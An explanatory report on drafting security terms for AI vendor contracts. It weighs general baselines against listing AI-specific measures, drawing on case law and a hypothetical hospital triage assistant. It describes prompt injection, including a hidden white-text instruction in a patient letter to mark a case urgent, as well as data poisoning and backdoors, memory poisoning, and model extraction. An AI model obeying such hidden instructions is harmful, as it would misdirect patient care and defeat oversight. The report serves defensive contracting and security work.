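# AI-specific security measures on top of general cybersecurity baselines: rate limits, input monitoring, training-data sanitisation and extraction defences

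## Security exhibits, general baselines and attacks on AI models

A security exhibit is a contract attachment that states the vendor's security duties, including how it will protect the customer's data, who may access its systems, what evidence it must produce and how soon it must report an incident. Many exhibits state these duties by citing a general baseline, a set of security requirements written for information systems of any kind. For an AI service, it is unclear whether a promise to follow the baseline obliges the vendor to defend the model itself. The main doubt is whether the vendor must limit the rate of requests to the model's API (the interface through which other programs use it), monitor for adversarial inputs, sanitise training data and defend against model extraction.

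Security exhibits vary in form. VEIC's *Vendor Information Security Requirements* (2026) is largely about proof. A vendor can offer evidence such as a SOC 2 Type II report (an auditor's report on how a service company's controls worked over a period), certification to the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, and summaries of penetration tests, in which hired testers try to break in. None of this evidence is specific to AI, and it would apply equally to a payroll system.

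The State Bar of Texas' *Law Firm AI Vendor Addendum* is more telling because the bar wrote it specifically for AI services. A law firm attaches it to its main agreement with the vendor. Clause 5.1 requires "administrative, technical, and physical safeguards consistent with industry standards" for confidential information and AI systems. At a minimum, these must include encryption, role-based access controls, secure software development, vulnerability management and penetration testing. The bar's companion document for buyers, the *AI Procurement Initial Due Diligence Checklist* (2025), has two questions under its security heading, one on access controls and one on encryption.

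The addendum addresses attacks on the model separately, in clause 4.2.3, under "Responsible AI Use". This clause requires the vendor to have documented procedures for securing its AI against prompt injection, jailbreaking (coaxing a model past its restrictions) and adversarial attacks. No clause mentions rate limits, the cleaning of training data or model extraction. Clause 3.3 bars the vendor from training on the firm's confidential information without written permission, but doesn't specify how the vendor must clean that data if the firm agrees. The two sides could disagree over whether the words "industry standards" fill these gaps.

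### How a contract borrows a standard

A contract can make another document part of the agreement by naming it, without reproducing its text. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference. *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services* (Bridge, Costales and colleagues, 2026), a set of model clauses for companies that buy AI, uses the standard wording for its exhibit on service levels: "attached hereto and incorporated by reference".

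The same device works for a document that neither party wrote. The US defence department's clause *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024) requires, in one sentence, that many contractors' systems meet all of SP 800-171, a publication of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). These requirements are a minimum, and the contractor must add other measures where it reasonably determines that adequate security may require them.

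Courts differ on how exact the reference must be. According to the trade magazine Electrical Contractor, one court required neither physical attachment nor specific language, while another required the contract to identify the outside document "beyond all reasonable doubt". Delaware law requires an "explicit manifestation of intent", as the law firm Morris James explains in *Federal District Court Explains Incorporation By Reference Rules*. A New York appellate court refused to treat a web page of terms as part of an agreement that mentioned it only in passing, according to New York Appellate Digest's *Passing Reference in a Contract to a 'Terms and Conditions' Page*. The case closest to the present subject is a 1946 California one, discussed in Adams Drafting's *Language to Use When Making an Ancillary Document Part of a Contract*. The parties had made their contract subject to an association's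 published rules, and the court held that the reference was too general to incorporate them.

"Consistent with industry standards" is vaguer than that, since it names no document. The phrase can still bind the vendor as a promise about the quality of its work. But a customer who alleges a breach would have to prove what the industry's standard was, and there may be no settled practice for a defence that is only a few years old.

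A standard cited by name can still be revised. The defence clause refers to the version of SP 800-171 "in effect at the time the solicitation is issued", which the department read as the most current revision. In May 2024, with a third revision weeks away, it told contracting officers to use a substitute clause tied to Revision 2, as Crowell & Moring reported in *"Miss Me with Rev. 3," Says DoD* (2024). More than two years later, the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) still required Revision 2. An exhibit that cites a standard without specifying the revision risks the same dispute, and private parties have no department to settle it.

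### NIST, HIPAA and GLBA

NIST is an agency of the US Department of Commerce that publishes technical standards and guidance but is not a regulator. According to NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions*, most organisations use its Cybersecurity Framework voluntarily, although an executive order made the framework mandatory for federal agencies. When a private vendor has to follow a NIST document, it is usually because a contract requires it.

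"NIST compliant" could refer to at least three different things. The Cybersecurity Framework sets out outcomes but does not prescribe actions for reaching them. SP 800-53, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), is a catalogue of specific controls in twenty families, and SP 800-53B sorts those controls into baselines. SP 800-171 is for organisations outside the federal government that hold its sensitive but unclassified information. NIST publishes tables that map SP 800-53 to the framework, but warns readers not to infer equivalence from them. NIST does not issue certificates for the framework, so a vendor cannot use one to clear up the ambiguity.

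HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, is the main US federal law on the privacy and security of health records. Its Security Rule binds health insurers, most hospitals and doctors, and their "business associates", the outside firms that handle patient data for them. An AI vendor can easily be a business associate, and the State Bar of Texas' guide *Data Privacy and Security* tells law firms to make sure any AI vendor processing patient data has signed a business associate agreement.

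The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 (GLBA) requires financial institutions to protect their customers' information. The Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule applies this requirement to lenders and other financial firms that banking regulators don't oversee. It affects vendors mostly through their contracts with those firms.

### The four measures and the attacks they answer

API rate limiting caps how many requests or tokens (the small units of text a language model processes) an account may send in a given time. It defends against attacks that rely on volume or heavy computation. In an energy-latency attack, for example, someone sends inputs that make the model use as much computation as possible, so that other users wait. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, that such an attack requires no inside knowledge of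 the model.

Rate limits appear in many AI contracts, though usually for commercial reasons. Bridge and colleagues advise customers to have the limits written into the order form so that they can plan their usage, and National Law Review's *Contract Architecture* (2026) places them among service levels, next to uptime and response times. Such a clause sets how much of the service the customer can use, but does not necessarily require the vendor to limit anyone else's use.

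Adversarial input monitoring means inspecting a model's inputs for any crafted to make it err, leak information or disobey its instructions. The usual attack against a language model is prompt injection. In the direct form, the user types the hostile instruction. In the indirect form, the attacker hides it in a web page or file that the model later reads for someone else. Vassilev and colleagues trace the weakness to developers building applications in which instructions and data reach the model through the same channel, so text that the model should only summarise can work as a command.

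Training-data sanitisation can mean removing malicious samples that an attacker has planted, or removing personal data and secrets. The first defends against poisoning, which can degrade a model generally or install a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour whenever it appears. The second matters because a model can memorise parts of its training data, which an attacker may later extract. A contract should specify which kind it means, because a filter for names and account numbers does little against a backdoor.

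Model extraction is the copying of a model's behaviour or parameters (the numbers it learned in training) by querying it. A common method is to collect many of the model's answers and train another model on them. This kind of training, called distillation, is lawful in itself but becomes a form of extraction when done without permission. Defences include rate limits, monitoring for suspicious patterns of use, and less detailed answers, for instance ones that omit the model's probabilities. However, a rate limit high enough for a busy customer may also allow an attacker to collect enough answers over time to copy the model.

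Much of conventional security aims to keep outsiders out. Encryption stops people without the key, access control stops people without an account, and penetration testers look for ways round both. An attacker with a paid account does not need to get round either. Vassilev and colleagues call the capability such an attacker uses "query access", the ability to send inputs and receive answers, and observe that these attacks use interfaces "readily available for normal use". OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on software security, lists prompt injection and one form of model theft under "threats through use".

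Poisoning requires more of an attacker, who must influence the training data, but it may not require an intrusion. Developers collect much of their data from the public internet. Some published datasets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains and change their content. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, continued to learn from its conversations. Vassilev and colleagues report that users poisoned it in less than a day. They also caution that poisoning is hard to carry out in practice, and the real cases they describe all involved systems that kept learning after release.

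Some of this overlaps with ordinary security. Vassilev and colleagues liken the flaw behind prompt injection to that of SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a web form passes an attacker's text to a database as a command. However, NIST (2026) published a workshop abstract in which one speaker listed prompt injection among failures with no equivalent in traditional IT. The two attacks differ more in their remedies. Programmers can keep commands and data apart when they query a database, but they have no equally dependable way of doing so inside a language model.

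### A hospital's triage assistant

Suppose a hospital buys a triage assistant. Patients describe their symptoms on the hospital's website, sometimes attaching a doctor's letter, and the assistant suggests to a nurse how urgent each case is. The vendor hosts the system on its own servers. To build it, the vendor took another company's general-purpose model (the base model) and trained it further, or fine-tuned it, on several years of the hospital's records. In the security exhibit, the vendor promises to comply with HIPAA and industry standards.

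Someone with a patient account could stall the queue by sending thousands of very long messages. A cap on each patient's account would stop this, but a cap on the hospital's account might lock out real patients during a flu outbreak, so the hospital has to know whether the limit applies to each patient or to the whole hospital.

Another patient attaches a letter that contains, in white text on a white background, an instruction to the assistant to rate the case as urgent. The nurse sees an ordinary letter. The account is genuine, the connection is encrypted, and the file contains no virus.

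Poisoned data could enter at two points. A patient could plant samples in the vendor's fine-tuning records if patients' messages flow into them. The base model could also have been poisoned through training data that neither the hospital nor the vendor may have seen. Fine-tuning does not reliably remove backdoors, and Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors in a pre-trained model survived it. The base-model company is also not a party to the hospital's contract. National Law Review's *The Risk Landscape* (2026) recommends flow-down obligations for such chains, which are terms that the vendor must impose on its own suppliers.

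The records also create a privacy risk. In a membership inference attack, someone queries a model to work out whether a person's record was in its training data. If the hospital had fine-tuned a model only on patients with a rare disease, confirming that someone's record was in the training data would reveal their diagnosis.

Extraction concerns both the vendor and the hospital. A rival with access to the assistant can submit thousands of invented cases and train a cheaper product on the answers. The hospital has a stake because, under the terms that Bridge and colleagues propose, it would own the fine-tuning done on its data, and because an attacker could use a good copy to rehearse other attacks unobserved.

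Several of these events might never count as a data breach. The white-text letter, for example, changes a patient's place in the queue but need not expose anyone's record. Bridge and colleagues therefore define two separate categories, though one occurrence can fall into both. An "AI Security Incident" covers attacks such as prompt injection and extraction, while a "Security Event" covers unauthorised access to customer data or a breach of the vendor's systems.

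### Three views of the exhibit

There are three views on whether the hospital should ask for more than its security exhibit already contains. The first is that it need not, because a general baseline already requires the vendor to assess and manage foreseeable risks, including those to a model. The second is that the contract should list rate limits, input monitoring, training-data sanitisation and extraction defences separately, because a general promise may not cover them. The third is that the parties should adopt a published AI security standard, such as the overlays that NIST has set out to develop. An overlay is a published set of additions and adjustments to a general baseline for one kind of system.

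The choice depends on what existing rules require of a vendor, whether the four measures work well enough for a vendor to promise them, and what a separate list would change for both parties.

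## The case for relying on the general baseline

People who think the hospital can leave its exhibit unchanged usually argue that an AI system is software, so existing duties to secure software already cover it. Lai and Spring, in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, write for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) that "AI is a type of software system." They want AI developers to start with ordinary good practice, such as using memory-safe programming languages and giving each known vulnerability a public identifier. NIST's Victoria Pillitteri called AI systems "fancy software with a little bit extra" at a workshop, according to OODA Loop's *NIST's AI guidance pushes cybersecurity boundaries*. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, notes that contamination is a risk for large data warehouses that involve no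 AI as well as for training data.

In *Cybersecurity Must Normalize AI to Secure AI*, Walls, McMullen and D'Hoinne (2025) of the research firm Gartner advise security chiefs to expand their existing governance, because most AI risks "do not need a new set of controls". The consultancy dig8ital says flatly that "NIST 800-53 already covers AI agents."

Most of these writers qualify the claim. Walls and colleagues accept that dedicated AI governance is useful for setting foundational controls, and dig8ital finds gaps in AI-specific incident response. Lai and Spring concede that inputs crafted to make a model misclassify differ in practice from the malformed inputs that programmers routinely screen out. NIST, in a paper quoted by ClearanceJobs, described AI systems as "predominantly software" but with different security challenges. These writers are also mostly advising on how to run a security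 programme, not on what a vendor has promised a customer. Four further arguments connect that advice to vendors' promises.

### Duties that grow with the threat

A technology-neutral rule requires a firm to assess its risks and respond to them, without naming particular techniques. The rule therefore covers a new attack, without amendment, once the firm ought to have recognised it.

New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) has taken this approach in Part 500, its cybersecurity regulation for the banks, insurers and other firms it licenses. When DFS amended Part 500 in 2023, it declined to add a section on AI, according to Sidley's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Coordinated Guidance on Frontier AI* (2026). It expected firms to cover AI in the risk assessments they already had to make. Section 500.9(a) requires a firm to update its assessment at least once a year,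 and whenever a change in technology materially changes its cyber risk. The assessment must allow the firm to revise its controls in response to "technological developments and evolving threats". Section 500.2(b) requires the firm to base its security programme on the assessment.

DFS has since relied on this structure more than once. In October 2024 it sent firms a letter about attackers who use AI and risks from the firms' own AI systems (Alston & Bird). DFS said the letter "does not impose any new requirements" (quoted by Skeath, McMurrough and Lauber of Covington, 2025, in *NYDFS issues guidance on AI cybersecurity risks*). In May 2026 DFS issued two more letters, on frontier models that speed up the discovery of software vulnerabilities. Sidley matches each area these two letters cover to an existing section of Part 500.

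Under a rule like this, the triage vendor would have to consider hidden instructions in patients' letters once the technique became known, even if the contract predated the attack.

But DFS still thought it worth listing steps for its firms to consider, even though they already had the general duty. It has cited earlier letters in consent orders, the settlements that end enforcement cases, so its suggestions carry some weight. A hospital has no comparable way to tell its vendor, halfway through a contract, what the general wording now requires. The vendor is the first to judge what is adequate. It could rate the risk of model extraction as low and do nothing, and the hospital would have to show that this was unreasonable. The May 2026 letters are also weak evidence on attacks against models, since they mainly concern attackers who use AI to break into ordinary systems.

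Of the four arguments, this one depends most on the wording of the rules. Part 500 expressly requires reassessment, but a promise of safeguards "consistent with industry standards" does not. The argument also depends on what the rule protects. If a vendor only has to assess risks to personal records, the assessment may not cover an attack that changes a patient's triage rating. The HIPAA and GLBA rules have their own wording on both points.

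### Lists that go out of date

Suppose the hospital gets the four measures written into its exhibit. Two years later, the vendor gives the assistant a memory that persists between conversations, and an attacker plants false notes in it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) lists memory poisoning among the attacks now aimed at AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction. The false notes are not training data, and a monitor that checks only patients' messages might never detect them.

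The vendor could then argue that the parties listed the defences they wanted and this was not one of them. When courts interpret a list in a contract or statute, they may infer that the drafter deliberately left out whatever it does not mention. This principle is called *expressio unius est exclusio alterius* ("the expression of one thing is the exclusion of another"). A lease that permits cats and dogs, for instance, probably does not permit a parrot. On this reading, a customer who lists four measures could end up with less protection than one who asked only for reasonable security.

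Participants at a January 2026 NIST workshop raised a similar worry about a draft guide to applying the agency's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. They asked NIST to leave out guidelines that were too specific, because the technology was changing quickly and such content would soon stop being useful, according to NIST. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists the guide's stability over time among the main themes. Even the guide's name has changed. The *Cyber SI Profile* page from NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre, now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the draft had "AI".

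The same participants also asked for use cases and illustrative examples, so they evidently did not think general language was enough. A document can contain both general language and specific examples. DFS called the measures in its 2026 guidance "a non-exhaustive list of best practices", and the Texas bar's addendum presents its list of safeguards as a minimum. Such wording is a good answer to the canon, which is only a presumption about what the parties meant. An article from the RSA Conference, a security industry event, concedes that perhaps nobody can list every new AI threat in advance, yet recommends matching controls to named threats such as prompt injection.

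The canon can also hurt a customer who relies on the baseline. An exhibit that names encryption, access control and penetration testing, but no defence for the model, could be read to mean that the parties meant to leave model defences out. SP 800-53 is also a catalogue, so it has the same weakness. The force of the objection depends on the words around the list. It is therefore a good reason to draft any list carefully, but a poor reason to say nothing about the model.

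### One audit or many

A vendor that hosts one AI system for fifty hospitals can show all of them the same SOC 2 report. If each hospital writes its own list of AI security requirements, one may want a rate limit per patient, another a limit per site, and a third a monthly record of blocked prompts. The vendor then has to collect different evidence for each hospital, and its security staff may spend time answering questionnaires instead of securing the system.

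Walls and colleagues argue that dedicated AI governance creates barriers to effective and efficient security. According to NIST, participants at the first workshop on its AI guide wanted less redundancy across frameworks, regulations and standards. Spring and Bawa of CISA argue in *AI Red Teaming* that AI testing must fit into developers' existing software testing. Vendors also have commercial reasons to prefer uniform terms.

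The extra work is plausible, but much of it comes from differences between the hospitals' lists. If fifty hospitals asked for the same four measures in the same words, the vendor could have its usual auditor examine them once. That would fit the advice to expand existing governance, and it is part of the appeal of a published AI standard. A shared report helps a hospital only if the auditor examined the model's defences. This argument is about cost, so it is equally strong whatever the rules say.

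### What causes AI breaches

The last argument is that attackers mostly get in through ordinary security failures, so a customer should worry about those first. Two practitioners interviewed for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) thought companies could avoid attacks through basic security hygiene. Pustozerova and colleagues cite studies in which attackers overwhelmingly preferred phishing, stolen credentials and supply-chain compromise to sophisticated attacks on the model, because the ordinary methods are cheaper and more reliable. Lai and Spring point out that an attacker can also change a model's output by taking over the system it runs on.

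IBM, which sells security products, publishes a yearly study of data breaches. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducts it at organisations that have recently had a breach. For IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), the institute's researchers interviewed 3,470 people at 600 organisations and asked, among other things, whether a security incident involving an AI model or application had led to a breach. The 2026 figures come from two IBM publications, *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) and *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), and from a law firm's summary, Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026).

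| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations studied | 600 | 602 |
| Period of the breaches | March 2024 to February 2025 | March 2025 to February 2026 |
| Organisations reporting a breach of their AI | 13% | 21% |
| Share of those without proper AI access controls | 97% | 92% |
| Most common type or cause | Supply chain, including compromised apps, APIs and plug-ins (30%) | Compromised APIs, apps or plug-ins (27%); cloud misconfigurations (27%) |

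Limor Kessem of IBM concludes that many of these breaches came from structural weaknesses in the surrounding systems rather than from flaws in a particular model. IBM's researchers blamed "basic enforcement gaps that don't even require attacker sophistication" (quoted in Cybersecurity Dive, 2026).

The access-control figures show that the victims lacked these controls, but that may not be what caused the breaches. Every organisation in the study had suffered a data breach of some kind, so there is no comparison group of organisations without one. Missing controls were also common in general, with only 40% of organisations in the 2026 edition using access controls on their AI models and data.

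Attacks on the models themselves were not rare among the AI breaches either. In the 2025 edition, 24% of the affected organisations reported model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model's answers), 21% evasion (manipulating inputs so that the model misbehaves), 17% prompt injection and 15% data poisoning. Organisations could give more than one answer. Only 78 organisations were affected (13% of 600), so the poisoning figure represents about twelve. IBM warns that its sampling was not scientific and that readers cannot apply margins of error to the results. In the 2026 edition, inversion and prompt injection were the most expensive incidents involving AI, averaging $6.07 million and $5.89 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches.

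The study's definition of a breach leaves out much of what the four measures are meant to prevent. The 2025 edition counts an event as a breach if it potentially puts at risk records containing personal information, financial or medical account details, or other confidential data. It counts an AI incident only if such a breach resulted. The white-text letter and the flood of long messages would probably not appear in the figures. A rival who copies the assistant through a paid account might not appear either, since the published list of incident types has no entry for model extraction. Organisations can also report only what they notice, and more than three-quarters of those in the 2025 edition did no adversarial testing of their models.

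An ordinary security failure and an attack on a model can also be part of the same incident. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) describes a conventional code-injection flaw that lets an attacker carry out a prompt injection by manipulating the model's inputs. Fixing the flaw would stop that attack but not the white-text letter, which doesn't depend on one. Cisco's *Comparing AI Application Security to Traditional Cybersecurity* goes further, describing AI threats as fundamentally new and something existing tools can't address, though Cisco sells security products too. Pustozerova and colleagues accept that sophisticated attacks on models are still uncommon, but want developers to prepare for them because the harm could be severe, especially when an agent can act on its own.

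The survey is a good reason for the hospital to ask about access controls first. The hospital cannot tell from it whether the vendor has also agreed to look for hidden instructions, because how often an attack happens does not determine what a contract covers.

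## The case for listing AI measures separately

Bridge and colleagues make the fullest case for a separate list in the toolkit they wrote for the Intellectual Property Owners Association. Six of the nine authors work for large companies such as Caterpillar and Capital One, and they drafted the clauses from the customer's side.

Section 11.1 of the toolkit requires the vendor to maintain a written security programme with five aims. Three are to keep customer data secure, guard it against foreseeable threats and prevent unauthorised access to it. The other two are to comply with industry standards and to protect against risks specific to AI. The AI risks it names are prompt injection, model inversion, model extraction, contamination between customers who share a model, and leaks from embeddings (lists of numbers that AI systems use to represent and compare text).

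Bridge and colleagues give two reasons for naming AI-specific attacks in a contract. A general security duty "may not encompass" attacks that traditional security frameworks leave out, and naming an attack gives the customer "a basis for breach claims" if the vendor does nothing about it.

The toolkit's wording supports the first reason. Without the aim on AI risks, the hospital would have to rely on a duty to protect customer data to cover the white-text letter. But the letter changes only a triage rating, which the toolkit classes as an output. The hospital could turn to "industry standards" instead, though these may not be detailed enough. OWASP's *Threats through use* compares the monitoring it recommends for AI with ISO 27002, an international catalogue of security controls. It finds that the ISO controls on logging and monitoring cover the subject fully but give no details on the patterns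 of AI attacks. A vendor could keep complete logs and truthfully say it follows the standard without ever searching the logs for hidden instructions.

### A copied model and the duty to give notice

Suppose a rival copies the triage assistant by submitting invented cases through twenty patient accounts. Every login is genuine, and nobody opens a real patient's record. When the vendor notices, does it have to tell the hospital?

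An ordinary breach clause may not cover a rival copying a hospital's fine-tuned model through the vendor's service. The Delaware Superior Court's *Travelers Casualty and Surety Company of America v. Blackbaud, Inc* (2025) quotes one such clause from the contracts of Blackbaud, which hosts donor databases for charities, schools and hospitals. Blackbaud had to notify a customer within 72 hours of discovering a "Security Breach", defined as any unauthorised access, use, disclosure, modification or destruction "affecting the confidentiality of Your Confidential Information". Under this clause, the hospital could argue that the model was its confidential information and that the rival had no permission to copy it. The vendor could reply that the rival received only ratings of imaginary patients, which the service gives to anyone with an account.

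The toolkit's "Security Event" category leaves a similar doubt, because it depends on misuse of customer data or a breach of a system that holds that data. The hospital's records remain customer data when the vendor uses them for fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned model falls under a different term. Although the toolkit makes the model the hospital's property and confidential information, neither status makes copying it a Security Event.

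The separate "AI Security Incident" category removes the doubt because it covers even attempted extraction. Clause 11.7 requires the vendor to report either kind of incident within 24 hours of discovering or reasonably suspecting it.

This duty to give notice is the strongest argument for separate treatment, but the clause has weaknesses. The 24 hours run from discovery, so a vendor that never looks for extraction may never have anything to report. The definition is also very broad. An assistant open to the public may receive failed prompt injections every day, and the vendor would have to report each one or argue that a failed attempt does not "affect" the service. A hospital that receives hundreds of such notices may miss a serious one.

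The vendor could also accuse the hospital of breaching clause 4.1.4, in which the customer promises not to copy the model through systematic querying or "permit any third party" to do so. The rival reached the model through the hospital's own website. If the hospital had let people open accounts without checking who they were, the vendor might argue that it had permitted the copying.

### The toolkit's controls and the four measures

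Section 11.3 lists the technical controls that the vendor must have. Six are ordinary: access controls, encryption, network security, vulnerability management, malware protection and audit logs. The seventh is a group of AI controls, which includes input filtering and prompt injection defences, output filtering to stop leaks of customer or personal data, separation between customers who share a model, and limits on the risk of inversion or extraction.

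| Measure | Section 11 of the toolkit | Rest of the toolkit |
|---|---|---|
| API rate limiting | No mention | Advice on usage planning; a possible safeguard against harmful content; a ban on customers circumventing limits |
| Adversarial input monitoring | Input filtering and prompt injection defences | A ban on customers interfering with the vendor's usage monitoring |
| Training-data sanitisation (malicious samples) | No mention | No mention |
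| Training-data sanitisation (personal data and secrets) | Output filtering, which acts after training | Advice to consider controls against memorisation |
| Model extraction defences | Controls limiting the risk of extraction | A ban on customers copying the model |

None of the references to rate limits creates a security duty for the vendor. The closest is a note on misuse of the service, in which Bridge and colleagues recommend rate limiting, filtering and content moderation to reduce offensive, illegal or dangerous content. They add that the customer may want a contractual commitment to maintain these safeguards. By contrast, the toolkit's service-level exhibit requires the vendor to guarantee a minimum number of requests per second. A vendor bound by that guarantee could still cap each patient's account, but it would be less able to slow the hospital's overall traffic during an attack.

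The omission of poisoning is harder to explain, because the introduction to section 11 lists fine-tuning pipelines among the new points of attack. Most of the toolkit's clauses on training data concern ownership and lawful acquisition. Clause 2.1 forbids the vendor to train on customer data, except for fine-tuning that the customer has requested. The triage assistant falls within that exception, and the clause does not address what went into the base model. Clause 8.1 requires the vendor to warrant that it acquired its training data lawfully, but a vendor could lawfully acquire a public dataset that someone had tampered with.

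The hospital could still argue that the toolkit covers poisoning. The definition of an AI Security Incident ends with "other attacks targeting AI-specific attack surfaces", and section 11.3 sets a general requirement for measures to prevent or mitigate such incidents. This open-ended wording also answers the objection that a list excludes whatever it omits, but it leaves the vendor to decide which measures are enough. For poisoned data, a hospital using the toolkit would again be relying on general language, though language about AI.

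### What vendors offer instead

Bridge and colleagues warn customers to expect resistance to nearly all of this. They predict that vendors will offer "commercially reasonable efforts" instead of specific duties, and compliance with a framework ("SOC 2 compliant", for example) instead of specific controls. They also expect vendors to resist commitments on training pipelines, prompt injection and model inversion, and to prefer summary reports to audits. These predictions come from lawyers who negotiate for customers, and the toolkit has no figures on how often vendors take such positions. Blackbaud's contracts do fit the first prediction. They used "commercially reasonable" to describe the company's promised security procedures, its policies for dealing with breaches and its efforts to mitigate the harm afterwards.

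Bridge and colleagues accept SOC 2 reports in place of on-site audits for routine compliance, but caution that the reports may not cover AI-specific risks. A hospital can read the report to see whether the auditor tested any control that checks what patients send to the model.

Accepting the toolkit's fallback on incident notice could hurt the customer more than it appears to. The fallback gives the vendor 72 hours instead of 24, and counts them from "confirmation" of the incident instead of its discovery. Extraction can be hard to confirm, since an account that sends hundreds of cases a day might belong to a rival or to a busy clinic. The vendor could investigate for weeks before the 72 hours began.

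### Data poisoning and liability caps

A shorter set of proposals fills some of the toolkit's gaps. In *Groups Using AI Tools Should Prep for Cybersecurity, Legal Risks*, a Bloomberg Law article, Rashbaum (2025) recommends that vendors warrant a list of technical controls. These include continuous monitoring of the model in operation and a forensic review of the training data to find and remove corrupted or malicious material, a kind of sanitisation the toolkit omits. Rashbaum would also have the contract define "data poisoning" and "data manipulation" as reportable incidents, and would let the customer try the model before accepting it and inspect its training data and code.

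That inspection right may be of little use for a product like the triage assistant. The vendor can show the hospital the fine-tuning records, which came from the hospital anyway, but may never have seen the base model's training data. Rashbaum mentions the theft of AI source code but not rate limits or extraction by querying. A customer who combined this article with the toolkit would have language on three of the four measures but no duty to limit the rate of requests.

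Rashbaum also proposes exempting security incidents, including poisoning, from the cap that most technology contracts place on the vendor's liability. National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026) recommends a similar exemption for data breaches or, as a compromise, a "supercap", which is a multiple of the ordinary cap. Like an ordinary notice clause, an exemption limited to data breaches may not cover copying of the model, in which case the ordinary cap applies. The toolkit exempts the vendor's intellectual-property indemnity from any general cap, but section 11 contains no such exemption for security failures.

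Vendor contracts can limit customers to recovering small sums. Blackbaud's contracts capped a customer's recovery at $25,000 or six months' fees, whichever was greater, and excluded indirect and consequential losses. Under terms like these, a hospital could prove that its vendor had ignored a listed measure and still recover only a fraction of its losses.

### General security promises in court

Bridge and colleagues' second reason for a list is that it gives the customer grounds for a claim. This reason holds only if a general promise gives weaker grounds. Courts have considered general promises in disputes over ordinary data breaches. None of the decisions below concerns an attack on a model, so they apply here only by analogy.

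The best support comes from *Silverpop Systems, Inc. v. Leading Market Technologies, Inc* (2016), in which the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit adopted the trial court's reasoning. Hackers had broken into Silverpop, an email marketing service that held a customer's list of nearly 500,000 addresses. The customer sued and pointed to several deficiencies in Silverpop's system for detecting intruders, but its negligence claim failed because it had no evidence of the standard Silverpop should have met. According to Silverpop, the customer's expert had not proposed any standards ordinarily used in the industry, and the customer did not rebut this.

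A hospital whose contract requires only "industry standards" could lose a claim because it cannot show that those standards included a particular AI security measure. If an exhibit to the contract named the measure, the hospital would only have to show that the vendor had not carried it out.

Bilzin Sumberg's *Federal Court Makes Data Breach Claims Harder* (2024) describes a case against the American Bar Association in which the customers got a little further before failing. The court accepted for the purposes of the motion that the association had made an implied promise, based on industry custom, to protect the information it collected. But the customers had not alleged how the association broke that promise.

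The later history of the Blackbaud case supports the opposite view. In 2020 an intruder used a customer's password to enter Blackbaud's systems and took files concerning more than 13,000 customers. Insurers who had paid for some of those customers' investigations sued Blackbaud on the customers' behalf. The Superior Court dismissed the first complaints because they did not identify any contract terms or explain how Blackbaud had broken them. It then dismissed the amended complaints, mainly because they lumped the customers' claims together and did not link the losses to a contract term.

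Insurance Journal's *Delaware High Court Rescues Cyber Insurers' Subrogation Claims* (2026) reports that the Delaware Supreme Court reversed that second dismissal in February 2026. The insurers had identified Blackbaud's duties and how it had allegedly breached them, and the court thought a reasonable factfinder could conclude that the breaches caused the customers' expenses. Those duties were general ones, to maintain safeguards and commercially reasonable procedures, so a customer does not always need a list of specific measures to avoid an early dismissal.

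Law360's *Del. Blackbaud Ruling Signals a New Era for Cyberinsurance* calls the ruling a procedural decision, and no court has yet found in the case that Blackbaud's security was unreasonable. The insurers also had unusually good material to cite: obsolete servers that received no security updates, an analyst's warnings, and a report by Blackbaud's own consultants noting that it had not required multifactor authentication. Few people would dispute that a company holding bank details should install updates, but a hospital complaining that its vendor did not cap queries per patient would first have to persuade the court that competent vendors set such caps.

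Other customers have succeeded with a general promise, at least for a time. In *Attias v. CareFirst, Inc*, the court called the customers' evidence "thin" but held that a reasonable jury could find that the insurer had broken an implied promise to take reasonable steps to protect their information. LinkedIn's privacy policy promised users "industry standard protocols and technology", which was closer to the wording of the hospital's exhibit. According to Crowell & Moring's *Allegation of Data Breach Alone Insufficient to Sustain Claims*, a federal court in California dismissed the users' case because they had not shown a legally recognised injury, a ground that did not depend on what LinkedIn's wording requires.

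Regulators have had mixed results with requirements for "reasonable" security. In 2023 Blackbaud paid $49.5 million to settle allegations by the attorneys general of 49 states and the District of Columbia, including that it had failed to implement reasonable data security and fix known gaps. The Federal Trade Commission had earlier ordered LabMD, a medical testing company, to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect consumers' information, according to WilmerHale's *Eleventh Circuit Concludes FTC Data Security Order Unenforceable* (2018). In *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit refused to enforce that order because it set an "indeterminable standard of reasonableness" and did not tell the company to stop any specific practice.

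A company that disobeys such an order risks penalties for contempt, so courts have reason to demand more precision in an order than in a contract, where the usual remedy is damages. The decision matters more to a hospital that wants a judge to order the vendor to improve its defences during the contract. An order to cap each account at a stated number of requests would be much easier to write and enforce than an order to provide reasonable security.

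The Silverpop customer also had a contract claim, which a list of security measures would not have helped. The claim was based on Silverpop's promise to protect confidential information, and the customer sought the value that its address list had lost. The court assumed that Silverpop had broken the promise but classed the loss as consequential, because the customer had paid for email marketing and not for the safe storage of a list. The contract excluded consequential losses. The triage vendor could make much the same argument about a copied model, since the hospital was paying for help with triage.

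## The case for adopting a published AI security standard

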